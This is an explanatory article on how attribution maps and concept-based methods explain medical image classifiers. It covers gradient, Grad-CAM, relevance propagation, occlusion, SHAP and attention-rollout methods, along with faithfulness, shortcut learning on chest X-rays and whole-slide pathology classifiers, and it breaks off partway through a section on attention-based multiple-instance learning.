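# Explaining medical image classifiers with attribution maps and concept-based methods

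## The classifiers and what an explanation of them should do

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image of the body or a tissue sample and returns a diagnosis or a probability, without giving reasons. Training adjusts the millions of internal numbers in a neural network, called weights, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. Inspecting those weights one at a time reveals almost nothing. Doctors who have to act on the output, and engineers who have to find out why it is sometimes wrong, therefore want to know what in the image produced it.

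Researchers use two main families of methods to explain medical image classifiers. Attribution maps, also known as saliency maps or heatmaps, score each pixel or region of an image by its importance to one prediction, and the scores are usually drawn as a coloured overlay. Concept-based methods estimate how much the prediction depended on visual features that a person can name, such as dense lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) or a fold in the tissue. Some of them let the user raise or lower a feature and see how the prediction changes. In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) argue that such changes explain a classifier of microscope slides better than a map of important regions can. How far this holds depends on the type of classifier and on what the explanation should do.

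The word "pathology" has two senses in this literature. Radiology papers use it for any disease finding in an image, such as a collapsed lung on an X-ray. It also means the medical specialty that studies diseased tissue, mostly under the microscope, and this is the sense used in "digital pathology" and "pathology foundation model".

### Classifiers of a single image

Much of the research on single images uses chest X-rays, often from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal X-rays from 30,805 patients of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software extracted the labels for the collection's 14 findings from radiologists' reports. A typical classifier shrinks each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and computes one probability per finding.

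Most medical image classifiers use one of two network designs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Early filters respond to edges and textures, and later ones respond to larger patterns. The last layers hold a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, whose cells still correspond to regions of the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares (196 in a common version) and turns each square into a list of numbers. It then repeatedly updates each list with information from the others, using weights known as attention. An extra list, which belongs to no square, collects the information used for the final classification.

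Seelaboyina and Khan (2026), in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It*, trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on ChestX-ray14. They scored them by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random image with the finding above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The best convolutional network first trained on ordinary photographs reached 0.808. A small vision transformer first trained on about 520,000 unlabelled chest X-rays reached 0.828. This transformer is a foundation model, a network that learns from many unlabelled images and then serves as a starting point for other models. Its lead depended on the fine-tuning settings, since it reached only 0.798 with those used for the other networks.

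Three-dimensional scans need an extra step to combine their slices. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) studies a breast MRI classifier that passes each slice through a vision transformer, combines the slices with a second transformer, and then chooses between no lesion, benign and malignant. It was right on 57% of test cases, though it was better at separating malignant cases from the rest (AUROC 0.81).

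In every design, the last layer produces a logit for each possible answer. A logit can be any positive or negative number, and it increases with the evidence for that answer. For a single finding, the classifier converts the logit *z* into a probability with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of 4 gives 0.98, so a large change in an already high logit barely changes the probability. When the answers are mutually exclusive, as in the MRI example, the probability of answer *k* is e^(*z*ₖ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all answers. The probability of "malignant" can then rise just because the logit for "benign" fell.

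The gradient of a logit with respect to the image measures how fast the logit would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Many attribution maps start from this gradient or from the gradient at a layer inside the network. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the whole image near the end of the network. In the simplest case, the logit is a weighted sum of these numbers.

### Classifiers of whole slides

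A digitised microscope slide, or whole-slide image, often has billions of pixels, too many for a network to process in one pass. Classifiers therefore usually work in stages, as in the system Qin and colleagues describe. Software cuts each of their slides into square tiles 256 pixels, or about an eighth of a millimetre, across. Their 10,484 slides gave 141.1 million tiles, roughly 13,500 per slide. A foundation model trained on tissue images turns each tile into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. A second, much smaller model combines a slide's embeddings to make a prediction about the whole slide.

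The second model learns from labels, such as "tumour", that apply to the whole slide and don't indicate which tiles matter. This is called multiple-instance learning. The attention-based form computes a weight for every tile and bases its prediction on the weighted average of the embeddings, while a simpler form, mean pooling, weights all tiles equally. *From Patches to Patients* (2026) compared 19 foundation models on 42 slide-level tasks using both forms. A model's results on single tiles largely predicted its results on slides, which suggests that success depends mainly on the quality of the embeddings.

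This complicates explanation, because most of the processing happens in computing the embedding. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* that an embedding's individual numbers have no clear meaning, since each one mixes several visual features. To separate the features, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few learned directions. A map of tile weights can direct a pathologist to a region, but it doesn't show which features in that region mattered, and it may highlight everything when the relevant tissue pattern covers most of the slide.

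### Shortcuts

The most pressing reason to look inside these classifiers is that they can be right for a bad reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In medical imaging, the word usually refers to the cue behind such a rule, which correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

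Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the classic demonstration in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. They pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, with X-rays from the NIH, where 1.2% did. A convolutional network could identify an image's hospital more than 99.9% of the time. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 for pneumonia. The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

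That drop alone could have other causes, so the researchers built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network scored about the same on images from those hospitals (0.739) as on images from Indiana (0.732). When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, its score rose to 0.899 on images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital's identity to predict pneumonia. Testing only on images from the two training hospitals would have made this fault look like an improvement.

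Chest drains are another well-known case. Drains treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier that detects drains can miss patients who have not been treated yet. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In its own test of a newer model, which used some incorrect drain labels, the gap was only 0.840 to 0.812, so the size of the effect varies with the model and the data.

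Slides carry similar traces. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes an evaluation of ten pathology foundation models in which the embeddings from nine of the ten revealed the medical centre with 93–99% accuracy. Any classifier built on those embeddings has access to this information, and an explanation should show whether the classifier uses it.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the classifier used. It is plausible to the degree that it looks right to a human expert, regardless of what the classifier used. It is stable to the degree that it stays the same when the image changes imperceptibly or the model is retrained. *Evaluating Explainability*, by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2025), uses "fidelity" for faithfulness and "consistency" for the part of stability that concerns small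 changes to the image.

A hypothetical case shows how an explanation can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a hospital sends most patients with suspected breast cancer to one scanner, which prints a small mark in the corner of every image. A classifier trained there learns to rely on the mark. Given an image with the mark and a visible tumour, it returns a probability of 0.95, and it would return the same probability if the tumour were erased. One method produces a heatmap that highlights the tumour. This map is plausible, because a radiologist finds it convincing, and stable, because faint noise in the image does not shift it. But it is not faithful, because the tumour does not affect the classifier's output. A second method highlights the corner, which is faithful but looks absurd. If this second map jumped to the ribs whenever the noise changed, while the probability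 stayed at 0.95, it would also be unstable, and nobody could tell from a single image which version of it to believe.

The first map is more dangerous because it gives the radiologist a reason to trust a classifier that will miss tumours at a hospital whose scanners don't print a mark. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) likewise argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on a risk score. Poolpol and colleagues note that a heatmap can indeed overlap a lesion because of the structure of the image, the preprocessing or the design of the network, without showing the evidence that the model used.

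An expert's approval therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it, since anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers have to test faithfulness by intervening, for instance by removing the highlighted region and measuring how much the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to pass every such test, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and kind of input.

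The stability of a map is hard to interpret. If the map changes a lot when the image and the prediction barely change, this suggests that the map is at fault, but only if we assume that the classifier reaches similar outputs on similar images in similar ways. Retraining on the same data can produce a network that is equally accurate but relies on different cues, in which case a faithful map should change.

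Lago and colleagues recommend checking explanations for consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and asking doctors to evaluate only those that pass. This order saves effort for a finished clinical product, but it is wrong for finding shortcuts, because a faithful map of a flawed classifier, such as the one that highlights the scanner mark, would fail the plausibility check.

### Added after training or built in

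Most attribution maps are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the classifier has been trained for accuracy alone. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model, so that it must make its prediction from something a person can read. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts named features and then computes the diagnosis from only those features. Both approaches are common. Of the 14 studies reviewed in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026), six used models interpretable by design, five used post hoc maps, and three scored the contributions of individual features.

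Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any other. Attention weights, for example, are part of the model's computation, but they don't necessarily show what mattered to the prediction. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined one attention unit of a vision transformer that concentrated on the corner of the image, where hospitals print text, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they painted over the text, attention moved towards the lungs. Yet when they switched the unit off in a diagnostic version of the network, predictions changed in only 5% of images, and no more often in the affected images than in the rest. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the result is equally consistent with a classifier that hardly uses the text, and the attention weights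 don't show which explanation is correct.

Explanations also differ in scope. A heatmap explains one prediction for one patient, while other methods describe what a model relies on in general. Pooling heatmaps can give a more general picture. Zech and colleagues averaged the maps of 100 X-rays and found that the corners contributed especially strongly to identifying the hospital. Using a general description to explain a single prediction is riskier, because a classifier that depends on lymphocytes across a thousand slides may have used something else on a particular slide.

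### What different users need

Developers want to find and fix faults, so they need explanations that are faithful to the model, even if they don't look good. A map that highlights the scanner mark is useful because the developer can then crop out that corner or collect different data. Explanations of the model's general behavior usually help developers more than explanations of single cases.

Clinicians have a narrower decision to make about one patient, which Lago and colleagues describe as whether to use the model's output or set it aside. They need a quick explanation of that patient's prediction, in terms they can check against the image. What makes an explanation good depends on the task. Pesapane and colleagues observe that a model for detecting current cancer should point to a lesion, whereas a model that predicts cancer several years ahead may legitimately draw on the character of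 the whole breast. For the second kind of model, a map confined to one spot could be misleading.

Researchers seeking biomarkers, the measurable signs of a disease or of its response to treatment, start from a classifier that does something no pathologist can do by eye, such as predicting a gene mutation from an ordinary stained slide. *HERO* (2026), a paper on a foundation model for cancer tissue, states that they need to know which regions drove a prediction and whether those regions make biological sense. Locating the regions meets only part of this need. Kim and colleagues looked for the visual features behind predictions of mutations in EGFR, a gene that guides the choice of drugs in lung cancer, and identified "hobnailing", a pattern in which cells bulge from the surface of the tissue like nail heads. A heatmap could have marked the same cells without showing that their shape mattered.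 Plausibility is a weak check here, because experts have no settled expectation about a feature that nobody has yet linked to the mutation.

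## How a heatmap is computed for a single image

Attribution methods differ mainly in how they define importance. Gradient methods use the gradient of the logit with respect to each pixel. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation divide the output among the pixels, so that the scores add up to a known total. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Methods for vision transformers can also trace the attention weights. Two methods can therefore produce different maps for the same prediction without either being wrong. In the formulas below, *y* is the logit of the answer being explained and *x*ᵢ is the value of pixel *i*.

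### Gradients and saturation

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it for images very close to the one being explained. The weights of that approximation are the gradient, ∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ. Software computes the gradient for all pixels at once by running the image forward through the network and then working backwards from the logit. The map shows the gradient's absolute value at each pixel or, in a colour image, the largest absolute value among the three colour channels.

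Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that taking it gave clearer pictures for everyday photographs, where a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. They kept the sign for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. Chest X-rays are closer to the digits in this respect. If a classifier looks for white patches in the lung, a positive gradient there is informative because it means a brighter pixel would raise the logit.

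A simple variant, gradient times input, gives each pixel the score *x*ᵢ × ∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ. In a linear classifier, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the output *y*. The maps look sharper than plain gradient maps, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, since a black-and-white edge in the image creates an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. A pixel with the value 0 always scores 0, so if 0 stands for black, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

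Both methods fail when the output no longer responds to a feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

A function of one feature, *x*, rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays at 1. If the input is *x* = 2 and *x* = 0 represents the feature's absence, the output is 1 with the feature and 0 without it, so the feature produced the whole output. But the function is flat at *x* = 2, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0, which means both methods give the feature no importance.

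A gradient map can miss important evidence because of saturation, which occurs when a model's output stops responding to additional evidence. Suppose a pneumonia classifier's score stops rising once a fifth of the lung is opaque. On an X-ray with half the lung opaque, slightly changing any one pixel has no effect on the score, so the gradient map can be blank over the area that produced the diagnosis. Computing the gradient of the logit instead of the probability removes one cause of saturation, because the probability is nearly flat when the logit is high, but units inside the network can still saturate.

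Sundararajan and colleagues turned the example into a requirement they call sensitivity: if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, state that all the methods they applied to brain MRI and chest X-rays meet this requirement. Their list includes the plain gradient, which fails the requirement in the example above.

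### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids the problem by looking at more than one point. The user chooses a baseline image *x*′ that stands for "nothing". The software fades gradually from the baseline to the real image, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients and multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's total change:

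score of pixel *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*y*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

In the example, the input moves from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second half, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the input's change of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole output.

The pixel scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a rule called completeness. If the logit is 4 for an X-ray and −1 for the baseline, the scores sum to 5, and a region whose scores sum to 2 accounts for 40% of the difference. Completeness can also be used to check the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise using more steps if the error is larger.

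Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how to divide it among the features. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second 0, because the first is smaller all along the path. A method based on Shapley values, described below, also satisfies completeness but gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They also argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four new sets of conditions that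 only integrated gradients satisfies. Such proofs help only a user who already wants those conditions, and they all assume that the baseline has already been chosen.

Each score is a comparison with the baseline, so the choice of baseline matters. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for photographs. They note that a near-zero output is not enough, since a picture of something else, altered imperceptibly to fool the network, could also produce one. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) calls the choice of baseline an open research question.

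On a chest X-ray, black marks places where the beam passed through almost unobstructed, usually because they contain air. A fully black X-ray resembles one taken with no patient, whereas a radiologist would compare the image with a healthy chest. A collapsed lung appears as a dark zone of air between the lung and the chest wall. Since the formula multiplies by *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, a black pixel scores exactly 0 against a black baseline, and a nearly black one tends to score close to 0, even if the classifier depends on it.

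Bare glass is white on a stained slide, so white is the natural baseline for an empty image. A black baseline gives empty glass the largest multiplier and gives dark cell nuclei, which pathologists examine closely, the smallest.

The choice of baseline can even reverse the sign of a score. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline to explain a network that classifies diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They found positive scores at the edges of lesions and negative scores inside, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. The negative scores may instead result from the black baseline. If a lesion is a dark haemorrhage and its darkness is evidence of disease, brightening its pixels from black to their true colour lowers the output. These pixels then get negative scores even though the classifier relies on them. With a white baseline, they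 would get positive scores.

Alternative baselines include a white image for slides, random noise, a blurred copy of the image and the average of the training images. Each gives a different comparison, so a published map is hard to interpret unless the researchers state the baseline. Gradient times input has a less obvious version of the same problem. Many pipelines rescale images so that 0 is the average brightness, which means that average grey pixels, rather than black ones, always score 0.

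### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps tend to look speckled, with high scores at seemingly random pixels. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The network might depend on those scattered pixels, or the gradient might fluctuate so sharply between nearly identical images that its value for any one of them means little. To investigate the second, they changed an image in tiny steps into a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel varied widely.

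Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to *n* copies of the image, computes a map *M* for each and averages the results:

smoothed map = (1/*n*) × [*M*(*x* + noise₁) + … + *M*(*x* + noiseₙ)]

Noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the image's brightness range worked well, and averaging over more than 50 noisy copies brought little visible improvement. The same averaging works with integrated gradients or any other gradient method.

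The smoothed maps looked more coherent in a sample of 200 photographs, but Smilkov and colleagues judged them by eye because they had no correct maps for comparison. The result supports the plausibility of SmoothGrad but provides little evidence about its faithfulness. *AdaptGrad* (2024) also points out that the added noise pushes some pixels outside the range of possible brightness, which creates new noise in the map. X-rays with large black borders are especially prone to this because about half of the random changes to a black pixel lower its brightness below the minimum.

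### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM avoids pixel noise by working on the last convolutional layer instead of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) chose this layer because its units respond to complex patterns and still correspond to positions in the image. The layer contains many feature maps, *A*¹, *A*², and so on, each a small grid that records where the network detected one kind of pattern.

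The method first gives each feature map a weight, which is the average gradient of the logit over the grid's *Z* cells:

*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted feature maps cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

heatmap at cell (*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ᵏᵢⱼ)

Suppose one feature map responds to hazy patches and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to clear lung and has a weight of −0.2. A cell with responses of 4 and 1 scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell with responses of 0 and 5 scores −1, so the map shows 0. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to 0 because these probably belong to other classes, and the maps located objects less well without this step. As a result, a Grad-CAM map cannot show evidence against a diagnosis.

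Finally, the software interpolates the grid to the size of the image, which makes the map look more detailed than it is. If an X-ray covering 35 centimetres of chest is shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels and the network has a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 5 by 5 centimetres. A lung nodule one centimetre wide spans about six pixels and fills roughly 3% of a cell. The same cell may also contain ribs, blood vessels and part of the heart's outline, and the map gives all of them a single score. After interpolation, the bright spot peaks at the centre of the cell, which can be 2.5 centimetres from the nodule both horizontally and vertically. The score can also depend on parts of the image well outside the cell, because successive layers of filters widen the area that each cell responds to.

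A coarse map can therefore show that a classifier relied on the upper left lung and not on a metal token in the corner, but not whether it relied on the nodule or on the rib that crosses it. The 14 by 14 grid in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used halves the cell width to 2.5 centimetres, which is still much wider than the nodule.

Feature maps from an earlier layer give a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the resulting heatmaps distinguished much less well between classes. They also multiplied the Grad-CAM heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation, a pixel-level gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The combined map shows fine detail, but that detail is not evidence for a particular class, because guided backpropagation alone produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph.

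Averaging the gradient over the grid also loses information. If a pattern counts towards a diagnosis at the top of the lung and against it at the bottom, its average weight may be close to zero, so it disappears from the map. HiResCAM, one of the variants that Poolpol and colleagues tested on breast MRI, avoids this loss by multiplying gradient and response in each cell before adding up the results, but its map is still limited by the coarse grid.

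### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treated the output as a quantity to hand back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. They call this quantity relevance. Each unit *j* divides its relevance *R*ⱼ among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

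relevance passed from *j* to *i* = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is the value of unit *i* times the weight of its connection to *j*, and *z*ⱼ is the total input to *j*. If a unit has a relevance of 2 and received inputs of +3 and −1, it passes back relevances of +3 and −1, which still add up to 2. Each pixel gets a positive score if it supported the class and a negative score if it counted against it.

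The basic rule produces very large values when contributions nearly cancel. If the unit has relevance 2 and received +3 and −2.9, the total input is 0.1 and the rule passes back 60 and −58. Bach and colleagues propose two fixes. The first adds a small number *ε* to the size of the denominator. With *ε* = 1, the unit passes back about 5.5 and −5.3, which sum to about 0.2, so most of the relevance is lost. The second divides the relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, with factors *α* and *β* that sum to 1. With *α* = 2 and *β* = −1, the unit passes back 4 and −2, which sum to 2. Users can mix the rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied the first to the final layer and the second to the convolutional layers.

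The map thus depends on choices unrelated to the classifier. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the total does not guarantee a unique or meaningful map. On the saturation example, the basic rule gives the feature a score of 0 because it assigns the whole output to the constant 1 in the formula. If the user redistributes the constants' share among the inputs, which Bach and colleagues allow, the score becomes 1.

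Sundararajan and colleagues raise another objection. Relevance propagation can produce different maps for two networks that are wired differently but give the same output for every possible image. This is a serious fault if the map is supposed to explain how the output depends on the image, but it matters less to someone who wants to follow the computation inside one particular network.

### Hiding parts of the image: occlusion, LIME and SHAP

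Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the picture, the network's prediction changed from "Pomeranian" to "tennis ball".

The size of the square limits the heatmap's detail, and each position requires one run of the network. A 16-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image takes 729 runs. The square must also add no information of its own, which brings back the baseline problem, since a grey patch over a dark lung may look like pneumonia. Duplicated evidence is also a problem. If an X-ray shows two nodules and either is enough for a positive result, covering one at a time leaves the output unchanged,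 so both score 0.

LIME hides several regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They then create many copies with random sets of superpixels greyed out and run the classifier on each. Finally, they fit a simple linear model *g* that predicts the classifier's output *f* from which superpixels are visible, by minimising

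Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

over all copies *z*. The factor *π*(*z*) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. To keep the explanation short, the model may use only a fixed number of superpixels, ten in one of their examples. Its coefficients are the scores.

In 2016, explaining one prediction from a large image classifier took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that showing and hiding patches cannot explain some behaviour, such as that of a model that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro". A medical equivalent would be a slide classifier that responds to the overall tint of the stain.

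SHAP divides the credit by a formula from game theory, the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, imagine revealing the regions of an image one by one, in every possible order. A region's score is the average change in output at the moment it appears:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ over sets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

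*M* is the number of regions, |*S*| is the number of regions in the set *S*, and *f*(*S*) is the output when only the regions in *S* are known. For the two nodules, let the output be 1 if at least one is visible and 0 otherwise. Whichever nodule appears first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each is first in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2, whereas occlusion gave both 0. The scores again sum to the total change in output.

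Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every possible set of regions. An image divided into 196 squares has 2¹⁹⁶, or about 10⁵⁹, such sets, so all practical versions are approximations. Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of sets and fits a linear model to the outputs, as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the coefficients approach the Shapley values. Deep SHAP is faster but works only on neural networks. It passes scores backwards through the layers by comparing each unit's value with its value for a reference input.

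Lundberg and Lee prove that the Shapley value is the only additive score that satisfies three conditions: the scores sum to the output, missing features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof assumes a fixed definition of "missing". SHAP is meant to average the output over everything the hidden regions might have contained, given the visible ones, but software often fills them in without regard to the rest of the image. The resulting chest image may look unlike any the classifier saw in training.

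### Attention in vision transformers

The simplest map for a vision transformer is last-layer attention. It shows how much weight the classification list (the extra list that belongs to no square) gives each square in the final layer. Software usually averages these weights over the layer's parallel attention units, called heads.

By the last layer, however, the list at each position describes more than its own square. Suppose a nodule lies in square B. In the first of two layers, square A draws entirely on B, and in the second, the classification list draws entirely on A. Last-layer attention then assigns all the weight to A, although the information came partly from B.

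Attention rollout corrects for this mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, noted that each layer adds the attended information to what was already there. They represent this by averaging the layer's attention matrix *A* with the identity matrix *I*, which stands for information that stays in place, and then multiply the layers together:

*Â* = 0.5*A* + 0.5*I*

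rollout = *Â*(last) × … × *Â*(2) × *Â*(1)

The map is the row of the result for the classification list. In the example, half of the final classification list comes from its own earlier content and half from A's list, which is an equal mixture of A and B. If the classification list drew on neither square in the first layer, the map gives A and B 0.25 each.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. They trained a small transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence was singular or plural, then blanked out each word in turn to measure its effect. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. In a larger model that classified film reviews by sentiment, the correlation with gradients was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Rollout can therefore be a clear improvement on raw attention, but the second result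 gives little reason to expect this in every model.

Neither of these attention maps depends on the answer being explained. For the breast MRI classifier, rollout would produce the same map for "benign" as for "malignant". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still argues that rollout reflects how a transformer routes information more closely than gradient methods do. That is a reasonable argument for using rollout to map where information went, but a doctor who wants to know why the answer was "malignant" needs more than such a map.

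Gradient attention rollout produces a map for one class. Before multiplying the layers together, it multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to that weight, so a connection counts only if changing it would affect the logit. *DRStageNet* (2023) applied a version of this to photographs of the retina. *GMAR* (2025) instead uses gradients to weight whole attention heads. Both methods rely on gradients, so saturation can affect them. Grad-CAM also works on transformers if the software arranges the lists of numbers for the image squares in a 14 by 14 grid, and its maps are about as coarse as the attention maps.

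### Requirements and current use

The table compares the practical requirements of the methods. A forward pass is one run of the network, and a backward pass is one computation of gradients or relevance.

| Method | Result | Typical cost | Tied to one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Unsigned score per pixel | One forward and one backward pass | Yes |
| Gradient times input | Signed score per pixel | One forward and one backward pass | Yes |
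| Integrated gradients | Signed score per pixel | 20–300 forward and backward passes | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Averaged score per pixel | About 50 forward and backward passes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Positive score per grid cell (7 × 7 or 14 × 14) | One forward and a partial backward pass | Yes |
| Relevance propagation | Signed score per pixel | One forward and one backward pass | Yes |
| Occlusion | Change in output per position of the square | Hundreds of forward passes | Yes |
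| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Signed score per region | Hundreds to thousands of forward passes | Yes |
| Last-layer attention | Positive score per square (14 × 14) | One forward pass | No |
| Attention rollout | Positive score per square (14 × 14) | One forward pass | No |
| Gradient attention rollout | Score per square (14 × 14) | One forward and one backward pass | Yes |

Most of these methods are about a decade old, and medical studies still use them. In their 2026 review of mammography, Pesapane and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and its close relatives dominate among heatmap methods. They attribute this to how easily Grad-CAM can be applied to existing convolutional networks. SHAP is common where a model takes measured features as input instead of pixels, for instance to predict whether a cancer will return. It is much easier to compute for a few dozen such features than for an image.

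Computing time also affects the choice of method. Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, note that integrated gradients and SmoothGrad take substantially longer than single-pass methods, and that LIME and SHAP are computationally intensive. For their system, which finds foreign objects on chest X-rays and faulty views in heart MRI, they chose NormGrad, a fast method. Unlike Grad-CAM, NormGrad combines gradients and responses at each location without first averaging the gradients.

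The spread of transformers has made the choice of heatmap method more varied. *An interpretable vision transformer framework for automated brain tumor classification* (2026) calls Grad-CAM the most widely used post hoc method in medical imaging, but uses attention rollout because its network is a transformer. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) compares Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout on blood cell images and breast ultrasounds. Poolpol and colleagues compare seven methods, all based on attention, gradients or both. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) tests attention maps against other common methods on four kinds of medical image and concludes that the usefulness of attention maps depends on the context.

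## Heatmaps for whole microscope slides

A heatmap of a whole slide usually has one score per tile. Most methods compute these scores from the aggregator alone, the small second-stage model that turns the tile embeddings into a prediction.

### Attention-based multiple-instance learning

Many aggregators build on the design that Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) introduced in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*. A small network first gives each tile embedding *h*ₖ a raw score:

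*r*ₖ = *w* · tanh(*V h*ₖ)

Training sets the numbers in *V* and *w*, and the function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The aggregator then converts the raw scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1 however many tiles the slide has:

*a*ₖ = e^(*r*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(*r*ⱼ)

The slide's embedding is the weighted average of the tile embeddings, *H* = Σₖ *a*ₖ*h*ₖ, and a classifier computes the logit *y* from *H*.

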